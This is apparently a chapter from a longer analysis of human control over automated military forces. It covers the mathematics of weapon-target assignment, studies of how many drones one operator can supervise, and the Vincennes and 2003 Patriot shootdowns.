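6. Which rules and designs could keep human control real? Supporters of advance limits think that commanders can exercise it before the fight, while critics doubt that such limits will survive a war that is going badly.

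## How fast the number of combinations grows

As a force adds units, the number of ways to combine them grows faster than the number of units. How much faster depends on which combinations one counts. A small force might have three sensors, three command nodes (people or posts that can order an attack) and three weapons. A large force with 30 sensors, 10 command nodes and 30 weapons has about eight times as many units.

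### Links, chains and assignments

Each of n units can link to n − 1 others. The product n(n − 1) counts every link twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links. This figure matters mostly to whoever runs the radio network. The number of possible kill chains is the number of sensors times the number of command nodes times the number of weapons.

An assignment is a complete plan that matches every weapon to a target. If there are n weapons and n targets, and each weapon must go to a different target, the first weapon has n possible targets, the second has n − 1, and so on down to one. Multiplying these numbers gives n factorial (n!) possible assignments.

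| Measure | Formula | Small force | Large force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between pairs of units | n(n − 1)/2 | 36 | 2,415 |
| Possible kill chains | sensors × command nodes × weapons | 27 | 9,000 |
| Complexity score | natural logarithm of the number of chains | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| One-to-one assignments of weapons to targets | n! | 6 | about 2.7 × 10³² |

Doubling the number of units of every type multiplies the number of chains by eight and the number of links by roughly four. The number of assignments grows much faster, since adding a 31st weapon and a 31st target multiplies it by 31. A computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need about eight million billion years to check every assignment for the large force. Clark and colleagues write that software could assess combinations exhaustively, which is realistic for 9,000 chains but impossible for whole plans on this scale.

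Clark and colleagues used the complexity score in their wargames. It is the natural logarithm of the number of chains, so doubling the number of sensors, command nodes or weapons always adds 0.69. The scale can mislead, since 9.1 is less than three times 3.3 but stands for 333 times as many chains. The score also leaves out relays, which reduces the 1,440 chains in the launcher hunt to 240, for a score of 5.5. It counts a chain even if the boat in it is out of range. The score might give a rough idea of what an enemy has to worry about, but it is a poor guide to the workload of the force's own staff.

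### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers have worked on the staff's side of the problem since the 1950s. In the standard version, several weapons may attack the same target, and the aim is to leave as little enemy value as possible. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, set it out in this form:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

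subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every weapon type i

- i is a type of weapon and j is a target.
- Vⱼ is the value of target j.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys target j.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type i sent to target j, which must be a whole number and can't be negative.
- Wᵢ is the number of weapons of type i available.
- Σⱼ means adding up over all targets, and Πᵢ means multiplying over all weapon types.

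The multiplication makes the problem difficult. Suppose a launcher is worth 100 points, one boat has a 0.8 chance of destroying it and another has a 0.6 chance. The second boat would do 60 points of expected damage alone, but only 12 after the first has fired, because the expected value left to destroy is only 20 points. The value of sending a boat therefore depends on where the others are going.

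Ahuja and colleagues credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. Strictly, the term applies to the yes-or-no version of the problem, which is whether any assignment can bring the surviving value below a given figure. A proposed assignment is easy to check, but nobody has found a method that answers the question quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

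This result concerns exact answers in the worst cases. Typical cases may still be easy, and an answer within one per cent of the best may take very little time. It also doesn't favour software over people, because a staff working with paper maps has the same problem. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (Nithyanand, Toohill and Johnson, 2014) also found that if the number of targets is fixed, a program can get as close to the best answer as anyone likes in a time that grows only moderately with the number of weapons. Many drones hunting three launchers would be an example.

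### Three boats and three targets

A small case shows how programs avoid checking everything. Three boats, each with one missile, have these chances of destroying three targets:

| | Launcher (value 100) | Radar (value 60) | Fuel store (value 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Boat B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Boat C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose first that each boat must take a different target. Multiplying value by probability gives the expected damage, which for boat A is 90, 48 or 5, depending on the target. An auction can then find the best plan. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) describes the method, which Bertsekas first proposed in 1979. Every target has a price, starting at zero, and a boat's profit from a target is the expected damage minus the price. The program picks a boat without a target and bids for the target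 that would give that boat the most profit. The bid raises the price by the gap between the boat's best and second-best profits, plus a small increment, here 1. Any boat that held the target loses it and must bid again.

| Bid | Boat | Profit from launcher, radar, fuel store | Target | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90, 48, 5 | Launcher | 43 |
| 2 | B | 37, 18, 5 | Launcher | 63 |
| 3 | C | −3, 30, 5 | Radar | 26 |
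| 4 | A | 27, 22, 5 | Launcher | 69 |
| 5 | B | 11, −8, 5 | Launcher | 76 |
| 6 | A | 14, 22, 5 | Radar | 35 |
| 7 | C | −16, −5, 5 | Fuel store | 11 |

The auction ends with A on the radar, B on the launcher and C on the fuel store, for 133 points of expected damage. Boat A is the best against the launcher, but it is also the only boat with a good chance against the radar, and it switches to the radar once the launcher's price rises high enough. Each boat finishes within 1 point of its best available profit, so the total is at most 3 points below the best possible. The next-best plan scores 125, so 133 must be the best.

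The small increment prevents a deadlock. In an example from Bertsekas, three bidders want two equally good objects, and a third object is worthless. Without the increment, two of the bidders take the same object from each other forever and its price never rises.

If boats may share targets, there are 27 plans that use all three boats, and this simple form of the auction no longer works. A greedy method called maximum marginal return chooses the assignment that adds the most damage at each step. It sends A to the launcher (90), then C to the radar (30), then B to the radar as well (9), for a total of 129. Moving any one boat would lower the total. But swapping A and B raises it to 134, and then moving C to the launcher raises it to 140, the best of the 27. The greedy plan achieved 92 per cent of that in three steps.

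### How large a problem computers can solve

One of Ahuja and colleagues' methods starts from a good plan and searches for exchanges like these, involving up to eight targets at a time. With 80 weapons and 80 targets, it took 0.156 seconds on an ordinary 2003 computer and came within 0.0003 per cent of the best answer. Finding the best answer and proving it was optimal took about 16 hours.

Size was not the main source of difficulty. With 80 weapons and 160 targets, one of their exact methods needed only 0.06 seconds, probably because few targets are worth a second weapon when targets outnumber weapons, so the problem is close to a one-to-one assignment. They also note that the greedy method always finds the best answer if all the weapons are identical. A force that buys a single model of drone gets only some of this benefit, because drones at different distances from a target aren't identical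 for this purpose.

Finding exact answers has since become much faster. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) found exact answers in seconds to problems that had previously taken hours. They also handled problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, far more than the thirty units in the launcher hunt require.

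These methods need all the data in one place, which jamming may prevent. In *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), each platform calculates how much damage its own weapons would add and sends the results to the others as bids. Every platform then accepts the best bid, discards those that conflict with it, and repeats until no bids are left. In simulations with up to 15 platforms, 30 targets and 10 weapons per platform, the method settled on good plans within one to three rounds of messages. On problems small enough to check completely, it came very close to the best answer.

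Mammadov and colleagues treat communication as the bottleneck, since the calculations take much less time than the messages. But their method makes each platform wait for bids from all the others before it updates the plan, so one jammed boat could hold up the whole group. A time limit would prevent that but could leave boats with different plans. The method also stops when no single change improves the plan, so it can miss better plans. On the three-boat problem, it would stop at 129.

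All these results assume that the values and probabilities are known. Ahuja and colleagues generated theirs at random because the real ones are secret. They also studied a single round of attacks against known targets, but a real enemy moves and reacts. If the launcher in the three-boat problem is an inflatable decoy, the best plan's expected damage falls from 140 to 48. That loss is more than eight times the gain from improving on the greedy plan, so a staff might do better to spend its time checking pictures of the targets than refining the plan.

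There is still an argument for software, but it rests on how quickly the data changes rather than on the enormous number of plans. Thirty weapons and 30 targets give 900 probabilities, one for each pairing. Reading these at one a second takes 15 minutes, and by then the boats have moved and many of the figures are wrong. A computer can update the figures and recalculate the plan continuously.

### Dividing the problem

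Commanders avoid listing every combination by giving each subordinate a sector, a few units and some standing rules. The economist Herbert Simon explained in a 1962 essay, "The Architecture of Complexity", why this often works. Many large systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts form groups, and parts interact strongly within a group but only weakly across groups. Over a short period, each group behaves almost independently of the others.

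Mammadov and colleagues prove an exact version of this for assigning weapons to targets. If two changes to a plan involve different weapons and different targets, their combined benefit is the sum of their separate benefits. The officers responsible for the northern and southern valleys can therefore improve their plans independently unless both want the same boat.

If the large force is divided into ten sectors, each with three sensors, one command node, three weapons and three targets, each sector has only six possible one-to-one assignments. That leaves 60 to search in total, instead of 2.7 × 10³². The number of chains falls from 9,000 to 90 and the complexity score from 9.1 to 4.5, so the enemy also has less to work out.

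The loss in performance depends on where the boundaries fall. If three lieutenants each have one boat and one target in the three-boat problem, the expected damage ranges from 83 to 133, compared with 140 when the boats can go anywhere. A commander who knows the boats well would lose 5 per cent by fixing the sectors in advance, but the worst division would lose 41 per cent.

Finding the best way to divide units among battlefields can itself be a hard problem. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) examines a commander who has too few units to win everywhere, in a model where the last units sent to each battlefield do the most good. It proves that this problem is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The hard part is finding a set of battlefields whose needs add up exactly to the units available. As with weapons, though, a good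 division may still be easy to find.

Clark and colleagues would also divide a large force, but they warn against splitting closely related tasks between commanders, who may set conflicting priorities and be unable to talk to each other. Tasks can become related during a fight. If the launcher's crew drives from the northern valley into the southern one, the northern boats may still be the only ones in range. Black and colleagues suggest that hierarchies may remain useful for tasks that aren't complex, meaning that small changes don't have disproportionate or unpredictable effects. The number of combinations doesn't measure this kind of complexity. A small assignment problem that the enemy keeps changing may be harder to divide than a large one with fixed figures.

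### Assigning a weapon and permitting an attack

The mathematics supports using software to assign weapons when a force is large, varied and constantly moving. It doesn't settle who should authorise the attacks, because the calculation starts from a list of targets and values that somebody has to supply. For example, Newman (2011) describes software that assigns Tomahawk cruise missiles to tasks in an existing strike order.

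In Ahuja and colleagues' version of the formula, using all the weapons is always at least as good as saving some, because every extra shot with any chance of success lowers the surviving value. Mammadov and colleagues include a cost for each weapon, so the program can save a missile that would achieve too little. Neither version has a term for people who live near the target. An engineer could add one, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give it.

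Refusing an attack hardly slows the calculation. Suppose an officer rules out the launcher because it is parked beside a clinic. The program removes it from the list and almost at once assigns A and C to the radar and B to the fuel store. The size of the assignment problem is therefore no reason to take away the officer's veto.

But fast calculation doesn't shorten a proper human check. The 2003 program could solve 240 problems, each with 80 weapons and 80 targets, in about 37 seconds. That is one problem for each of the coastal headquarters' hourly proposals, but officers would still need five minutes to check each proposal.

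## How many machines one person can supervise

The number of officers a dispersed force needs depends on how many machines each officer can supervise. Designers want each officer to supervise many. "If you have one pilot per robot, you've defeated the purpose," the researcher Nowzari says in George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026). Nowzari's team hopes that one or two people will manage hundreds of robots with the help of three software assistants, and the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator project has a similar goal. Experiments over more than twenty years have produced answers ranging from one machine per person to more than a hundred, and much of that range comes from differences in what the person had to decide.

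### The fan-out formula

Fan-out estimates how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it to measure how much of a person's attention a robot demands. The usual formula uses neglect time, which is how long a machine can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long a person takes to correct it.

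Suppose a camera drone can fly for 60 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 15 seconds. Once the operator has helped one drone, there are 60 seconds before it needs help again, which is enough time to help four others. The total is those four plus the original drone:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5

This operator never rests, because five interactions of 15 seconds fill the 75-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four drones would keep this operator busy 80 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent, so three may be a sensible limit even if everything goes smoothly.

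Drones also don't ask for help one at a time. Two may need it together, in which case one has to queue. A drone may also be in trouble without the operator noticing. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction comes with 15 seconds of waiting, the result is 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1, or 3. Adding this wait makes most sense when the operator hasn't noticed a problem, because that time is lost. While a drone queues, the operator is helping another one, so counting the full delay makes the estimate rather cautious.

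Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulated attack on air defences. Twelve people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four drones. The software's help ranged from showing a table of times to arming and firing the weapons itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Unnoticed trouble caused 63 per cent of the waiting when seven events in half an hour forced a change of plan, and 72 per cent when 13 did. Some people forgot to fire, or let a drone fly into a danger area. Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent. The cut was still 36 per cent with the version that fired by itself, whose users had to judge whether each attack was appropriate and change routes and plans when something unexpected happened.

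People struggled most with a version that warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing. Only three people used each version, though. Everyone had four drones, so the predictions come from putting measured delays into the formula, and nobody tested them with more or fewer drones.

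### Why the estimates tend to be too high

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck. The results were much too high, because real users didn't leave robots alone that long. They redirected a robot before it reached a dead end, or gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring how long a robot kept making progress after each command.

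They also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, since the user has to check all of them, choose one and remember what it was doing. In the example above, if each additional drone adds 1.5 seconds to every interaction, the operator can manage four drones instead of five, even with no waiting. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's users reached a plateau at about eight robots, with diminishing returns beyond that.

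*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate how many robots people manage. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its user thinks it can. With a better robot, one person could supervise more of them, but the user gets the full benefit only by judging correctly how long each can work alone. A navy could therefore buy drones that fly safely unsupervised for ten minutes and gain little if its officers still check them every minute.

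*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, found through mathematics and simulation that the largest manageable team always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate, and that the order in which robots get attention affects this maximum. The disagreement may come from the method, since a simulated operator who follows a schedule doesn't keep watching a robot out of distrust.

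### Counting groups instead of machines

The formula suits an operator with four aircraft on separate routes, because helping one does nothing for the others. In a swarm, a single order can direct twenty drones. If giving the order takes 15 seconds and the group can then work alone for 60, the formula still gives five, but that now means five groups, or 100 drones. With ten drones in each group, the same operator would supervise 50. The total depends on group size, which is a design choice and not a measure of the operator's ability.

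Drones in a group also affect one another. A drone with a full battery can replace one that is running low, so the operator can ignore the group for longer. But drones taking off from the same place can block each other's paths, which gives the operator more work. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* reports some swarm tasks with no plateau.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that people need to command machines in groups to supervise large numbers of them, but that they then see less of each machine and have less power to direct it. In the launcher hunt, an officer who orders twelve camera drones to search the coast may not know that one has a dirty lens, which matters little unless its picture becomes the reason for an attack.

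### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known field test of group command took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the last of six exercises in DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

The robots were one type of ground vehicle and four types of drone, all small commercial machines costing roughly $750 to $3,900 each. Across the exercise, the team had up to 44 ground vehicles and 139 drones, plus up to 100 simulated vehicles that the commander directed in the same way. The main shifts used 81 to 93 real vehicles.

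The figure of a hundred is a total over a period of time. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so fewer vehicles were moving at any one moment. On 16 November, one commander had 91 real vehicles available and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The shift with the most real vehicles, 140, had two commanders.

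The commander worked in a room with no view of the swarm and saw the town as a three-dimensional model through a virtual reality headset. The commander started each phase of a prepared mission plan, watched the results and issued further orders, such as to survey a building, stop or return to the launch area. The robots first gathered intelligence, then located an important target and finally secured it. Printed tags represented enemy fighters, civilians, explosives and clues, and some could disable a robot.

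Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone recorded speech and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, hearing and speaking load. The researchers added an estimate of visual load and combined all five estimates into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

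Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) reached the overload threshold. The share was 16 per cent during the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds the following day, while the commander was trying to direct only 30 simulated vehicles and the communications system kept failing.

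That episode suggests that faults can matter more than the number of machines. Both commanders also said that talking to colleagues added to their workload. Urban Air Mobility News reports a similar result from research on operators who each handled several drones, in which communication demands affected workload more than the number of drones did.

The 3.1 per cent is a rough figure. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual load, taken from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. If the load of watching a hundred robots is mainly visual, the score would leave most of it out. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress probably raised the score at times by raising the commander's heart rate, so the errors don't all bias the score in the same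 direction.

### What the commander did not decide

Much of the work never reached the OFFSET commander:

- Software usually chose which vehicles would carry out an order, based on their equipment and distance.
- The vehicles planned their own routes, tried to clear their own blockages and could swap places when a battery ran low.
- On-board cameras read the tags, and a lookup table supplied their meaning. Nobody had to judge whether a blurred figure was a fighter or a civilian.
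- The display hid objects that the software considered less relevant.
- Other people acted as safety spotters, changed batteries and often told the commander which plan or order to issue next.

The first plan of the 16 November shift contained eight orders, each covering many vehicles. Eight is therefore a better measure of the commander's task than 91 for comparison with the older experiments.

The commanders described what happened when this help failed. In one early shift, the software couldn't be trusted to keep real and simulated drones apart, so a commander had to pick out simulated ones individually, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. The commander described feeling "red lined". Without automatic selection, the commanders were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for larger decisions. When position reports fell at least half a minute behind, they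 still issued orders but were "flying blind".

The two commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system. An officer with a few weeks' training might do much worse, although better software could narrow the gap. Julie Adams has also been cautious about civilian uses. She told the Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step towards large delivery fleets, not a final solution.

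### When the fleet grows or shrinks

A force in combat loses drones and receives replacements, so the number an officer watches keeps changing. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies of how such changes affect workload. Participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In one study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that stayed the same size or changed by two between clips. In the other, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones that could change by up to 16.

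When a swarm grew slightly, people generally reported a workload equal to or lower than that of people who had watched a swarm of the new size throughout. When it shrank slightly, they generally reported an equal or higher workload. Twelve drones therefore tended to feel harder after fourteen than after ten. These small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the swarm grew or shrank by eight drones, the workload pattern disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

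Hunt and colleagues think that a large jump shocks people into a mental reset. This is a guess, because one version of their hypothesis predicted that large jumps would affect workload more than small ones, and the opposite happened. The effects were modest, and software could spot a missing drone. Still, the results suggest that an officer who has just lost two of twelve camera drones may not feel immediate relief from having fewer to watch.

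In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, in seven-minute sessions. The pilots could redirect a drone or fly it by hand when its satellite navigation failed. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
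|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (1 is best) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (1 is best) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points for the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

As the fleet grew, total output kept rising even after the pilots' knowledge of individual drones had dropped. A headquarters that measured only output would choose 15 drones, while one that needed its operators to know which drones were in trouble might stop at five. Output per drone may have been lower at 15 partly because the buildings had only 532 inspection points and the fleet was running out of points to inspect.

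Pilots tried to improve the plan when they supervised five drones, but mostly reacted to alarms when they supervised 15. One pilot said that five would be comfortable and ten "pushing it", but "15 I only do in a simulator". The fan-out formula gave 10.6 drones. Xu and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound and consider five to ten a more practical range. They did not test emergencies or military missions.

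### Workload is not judgment

Sceptics can take OFFSET as evidence that coordination overload is manageable. If one person can direct a hundred robots through a town and exceed the overload threshold only 3 per cent of the time, a staff of four should be able to run the thirty units in the launcher hunt without giving up its authority. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly predicts that small teams will run many platforms with software that combines video feeds, ranks alerts and signals when a person should step in.

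Critics of automation can argue that the numbers are so high because of the same list of functions. In Oregon State University's account of the research, Adams similarly said the commanders weren't driving each vehicle, because "a single human can't do that". They chose plays, like an American football quarterback. An order to a large enough group can raise the number of machines almost without limit. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software that coordinates 200 simulated aircraft while a human keeps the power to override it. That figure measures how many aircraft the software can coordinate, and a person could hold the same formal power over 2,000.

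The critics describe how OFFSET worked more accurately, but that doesn't mean the commander had no real control. Choosing which building to search is a real decision, and a person can make it well without choosing the drones. It is harder to tell whether the commander knew enough to make it well, and the workload scores don't measure that. Heart rate may show that someone is under strain, but not whether they sent the robots to the right building. A low workload score can even be a bad sign. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the largest delays came when the operator was doing nothing because they hadn't noticed that a drone needed help.

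None of these experiments included an enemy who studied the operator's habits and adapted, and no participant had to decide whether a real person would die. The groups were also small: two commanders, six pilots, twelve people with four drones each, and 34 people watching clips. Researchers can find a problem with a design by testing so few people, but they can't justify a staffing rule for a navy that way.

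One person could probably supervise far fewer machines if the decisions were lethal, because those decisions take longer. Suppose a camera drone and an armed boat can each work alone for 25 minutes. If redirecting a drone takes 15 seconds, one officer can supervise 101 drones under the simple formula (1,500 ÷ 15 + 1). If checking a boat's proposed attack takes five minutes, the same officer can supervise only six boats (1,500 ÷ 300 + 1). To supervise 101 boats, the officer would have to approve each attack in 15 seconds or let the boats attack without approval.

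## What the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns show

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, and another American jet attacked a Patriot radar. The official inquiries partly support both critics of automation and supporters of limits set in advance.

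### Seven minutes over the Gulf

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The team had tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which recorded the height, speed and position of each contact and most operators' button presses. The tapes couldn't show what Captain Will Rogers and the two officers closest to the decision had called up on their consoles.

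The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The gunboats had been challenging merchant ships, and one group had fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. At 10:13 Iranian time, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats. Rogers was directing both ships and, from about 10:20, USS Sides, some 18 nautical miles away.

Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, at 10:17. Iran's air force used the same airport and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before. The airliner flew almost straight towards the Vincennes.

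| Time | Airliner's recorded height and distance | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Just airborne, 47 miles | An operator labels the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 4,000 feet, 40 miles | The crew sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14, and the forward gun jams |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | The senior air defence officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
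| 10:22 | 10,000 feet, 20 miles | Rogers holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | Operators report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 12,950 feet, 10 miles | The crew fires two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

At about 10:21 a crew member saw the contact climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be an airliner. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the report, thought the real decision took less than a minute. Rogers kept the main display on the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. After the front gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the rear gun to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the consoles.

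The F-14 label probably came from a real signal sent by another aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to coded radio signals, in a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the identification supervisor's separate IFF display briefly showed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

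The supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the separate display collected replies from a fixed area, which stayed at Bandar Abbas until somebody moved it by hand. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. The main computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner.

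### Why the crew reported a descent

As the airliner came within about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began announcing over the internal circuit that it was descending, and was reportedly yelling by the end. The senior air defence officer sat at a console that would have shown the plane climbing, but passed the report to Rogers without checking it against the console. The officer later testified to having had "no reason to doubt" the operators. The large screens Rogers used couldn't display a contact's current altitude.

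Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist and, drawing on their advice, concluded in his report that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Their term "scenario fulfillment" describes how people convinced that a fighter is attacking may reject information that doesn't fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator could have misread the console, or read out only distances, which listeners mistook for altitudes. Someone expecting an altitude could hear "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet.

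Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, makes the case for a different explanation, which came from interviews with Rogers. On this account, somebody looked up the wrong aircraft:

1. The Vincennes gave the airliner the track number 4474, while the Sides, which shared data with it, used 4131.
2. Aegis recognised the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. It did not alert anyone to the change.
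3. The destroyer USS Spruance gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship brought that track into the Vincennes's network.
4. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and got the speed and height of the A-6, which was descending.

The US Department of Defense report says that no such crossover occurred. Yet its timeline records that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22 and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. After the attack, the Vincennes reported that its target had been descending at 445 knots. The tapes never show the airliner flying faster than 385 knots. The close match in speed is good evidence that the crew's reports included the A-6's figures.

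Dotterway's statistics are less informative. The correlation between height and distance in the recorded data is −0.293 with the 4474 entry included and −0.997 with it excluded. This confirms that the entry belongs to another aircraft, which was already obvious from the distance of 110 miles, but it can't show that anybody mistook that aircraft for the airliner.

The two explanations are compatible. A five-second mistake could have started the reports of a descent, but it doesn't explain why they went on until the missiles launched or why the air defence officer didn't look at the console. Expectation could account for both. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper, offers the confusion over track numbers as one possible explanation. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical command, treats it as fact.

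### What the inquiry left out

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information available and recommended no discipline. Crist nevertheless sent the air defence officer a letter of censure for not checking the reports. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended withdrawing it, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

Crist and Crowe also disagreed about whether the false reports of a descent made any difference. Crist thought the last one might have been "pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because Rogers still faced an unidentified aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was flying towards the ship and wasn't answering. Even at 13,000 feet it could have attacked. If Crowe was right, accurate information about the airliner's height would probably not have saved it. Fogarty, however, thought Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been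 the only source of information.

Later critics focused on how the fight began. The public version of the inquiry left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, Rogers received permission to fire on the gunboats at 10:11, and they turned towards the ship only at 10:12. Crowe revealed the 10:12 time to Congress in 1992. The Pentagon's first statements were also wrong. Fogarty's findings contradicted Crowe's early claims that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Cox accepts the inquiry's account of the shootdown itself.

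This criticism matters because Rogers had helped to create the overload. The inquiry treats the gunboats mostly as a source of pressure on the crew. If the Vincennes had kept its distance from them, the officers would still have had only seven minutes to assess the airliner, but they could have given it much more of their attention.

Captain David Carlson of the Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat, because it was climbing, slow and emitting no fighter radar signals. Some of his operators also recognised its transponder code as that of a commercial flight. The Vincennes had better radar and an intelligence team, so Carlson thought of Rogers, "He must know something I don't know", and did not challenge him. Carlson's decision was easier because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner wasn't flying straight at it, but enough information was still available at sea to identify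 the airliner correctly.

### Three Patriot incidents

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first of the 2003 shootdowns. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

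The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered many types from around the world. The British board of inquiry thought it should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could check the encrypted Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

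The crew also had no direct connection to its battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Messages went by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Planners had also written the return procedures without accounting for where the Patriots were or where their missiles could reach.

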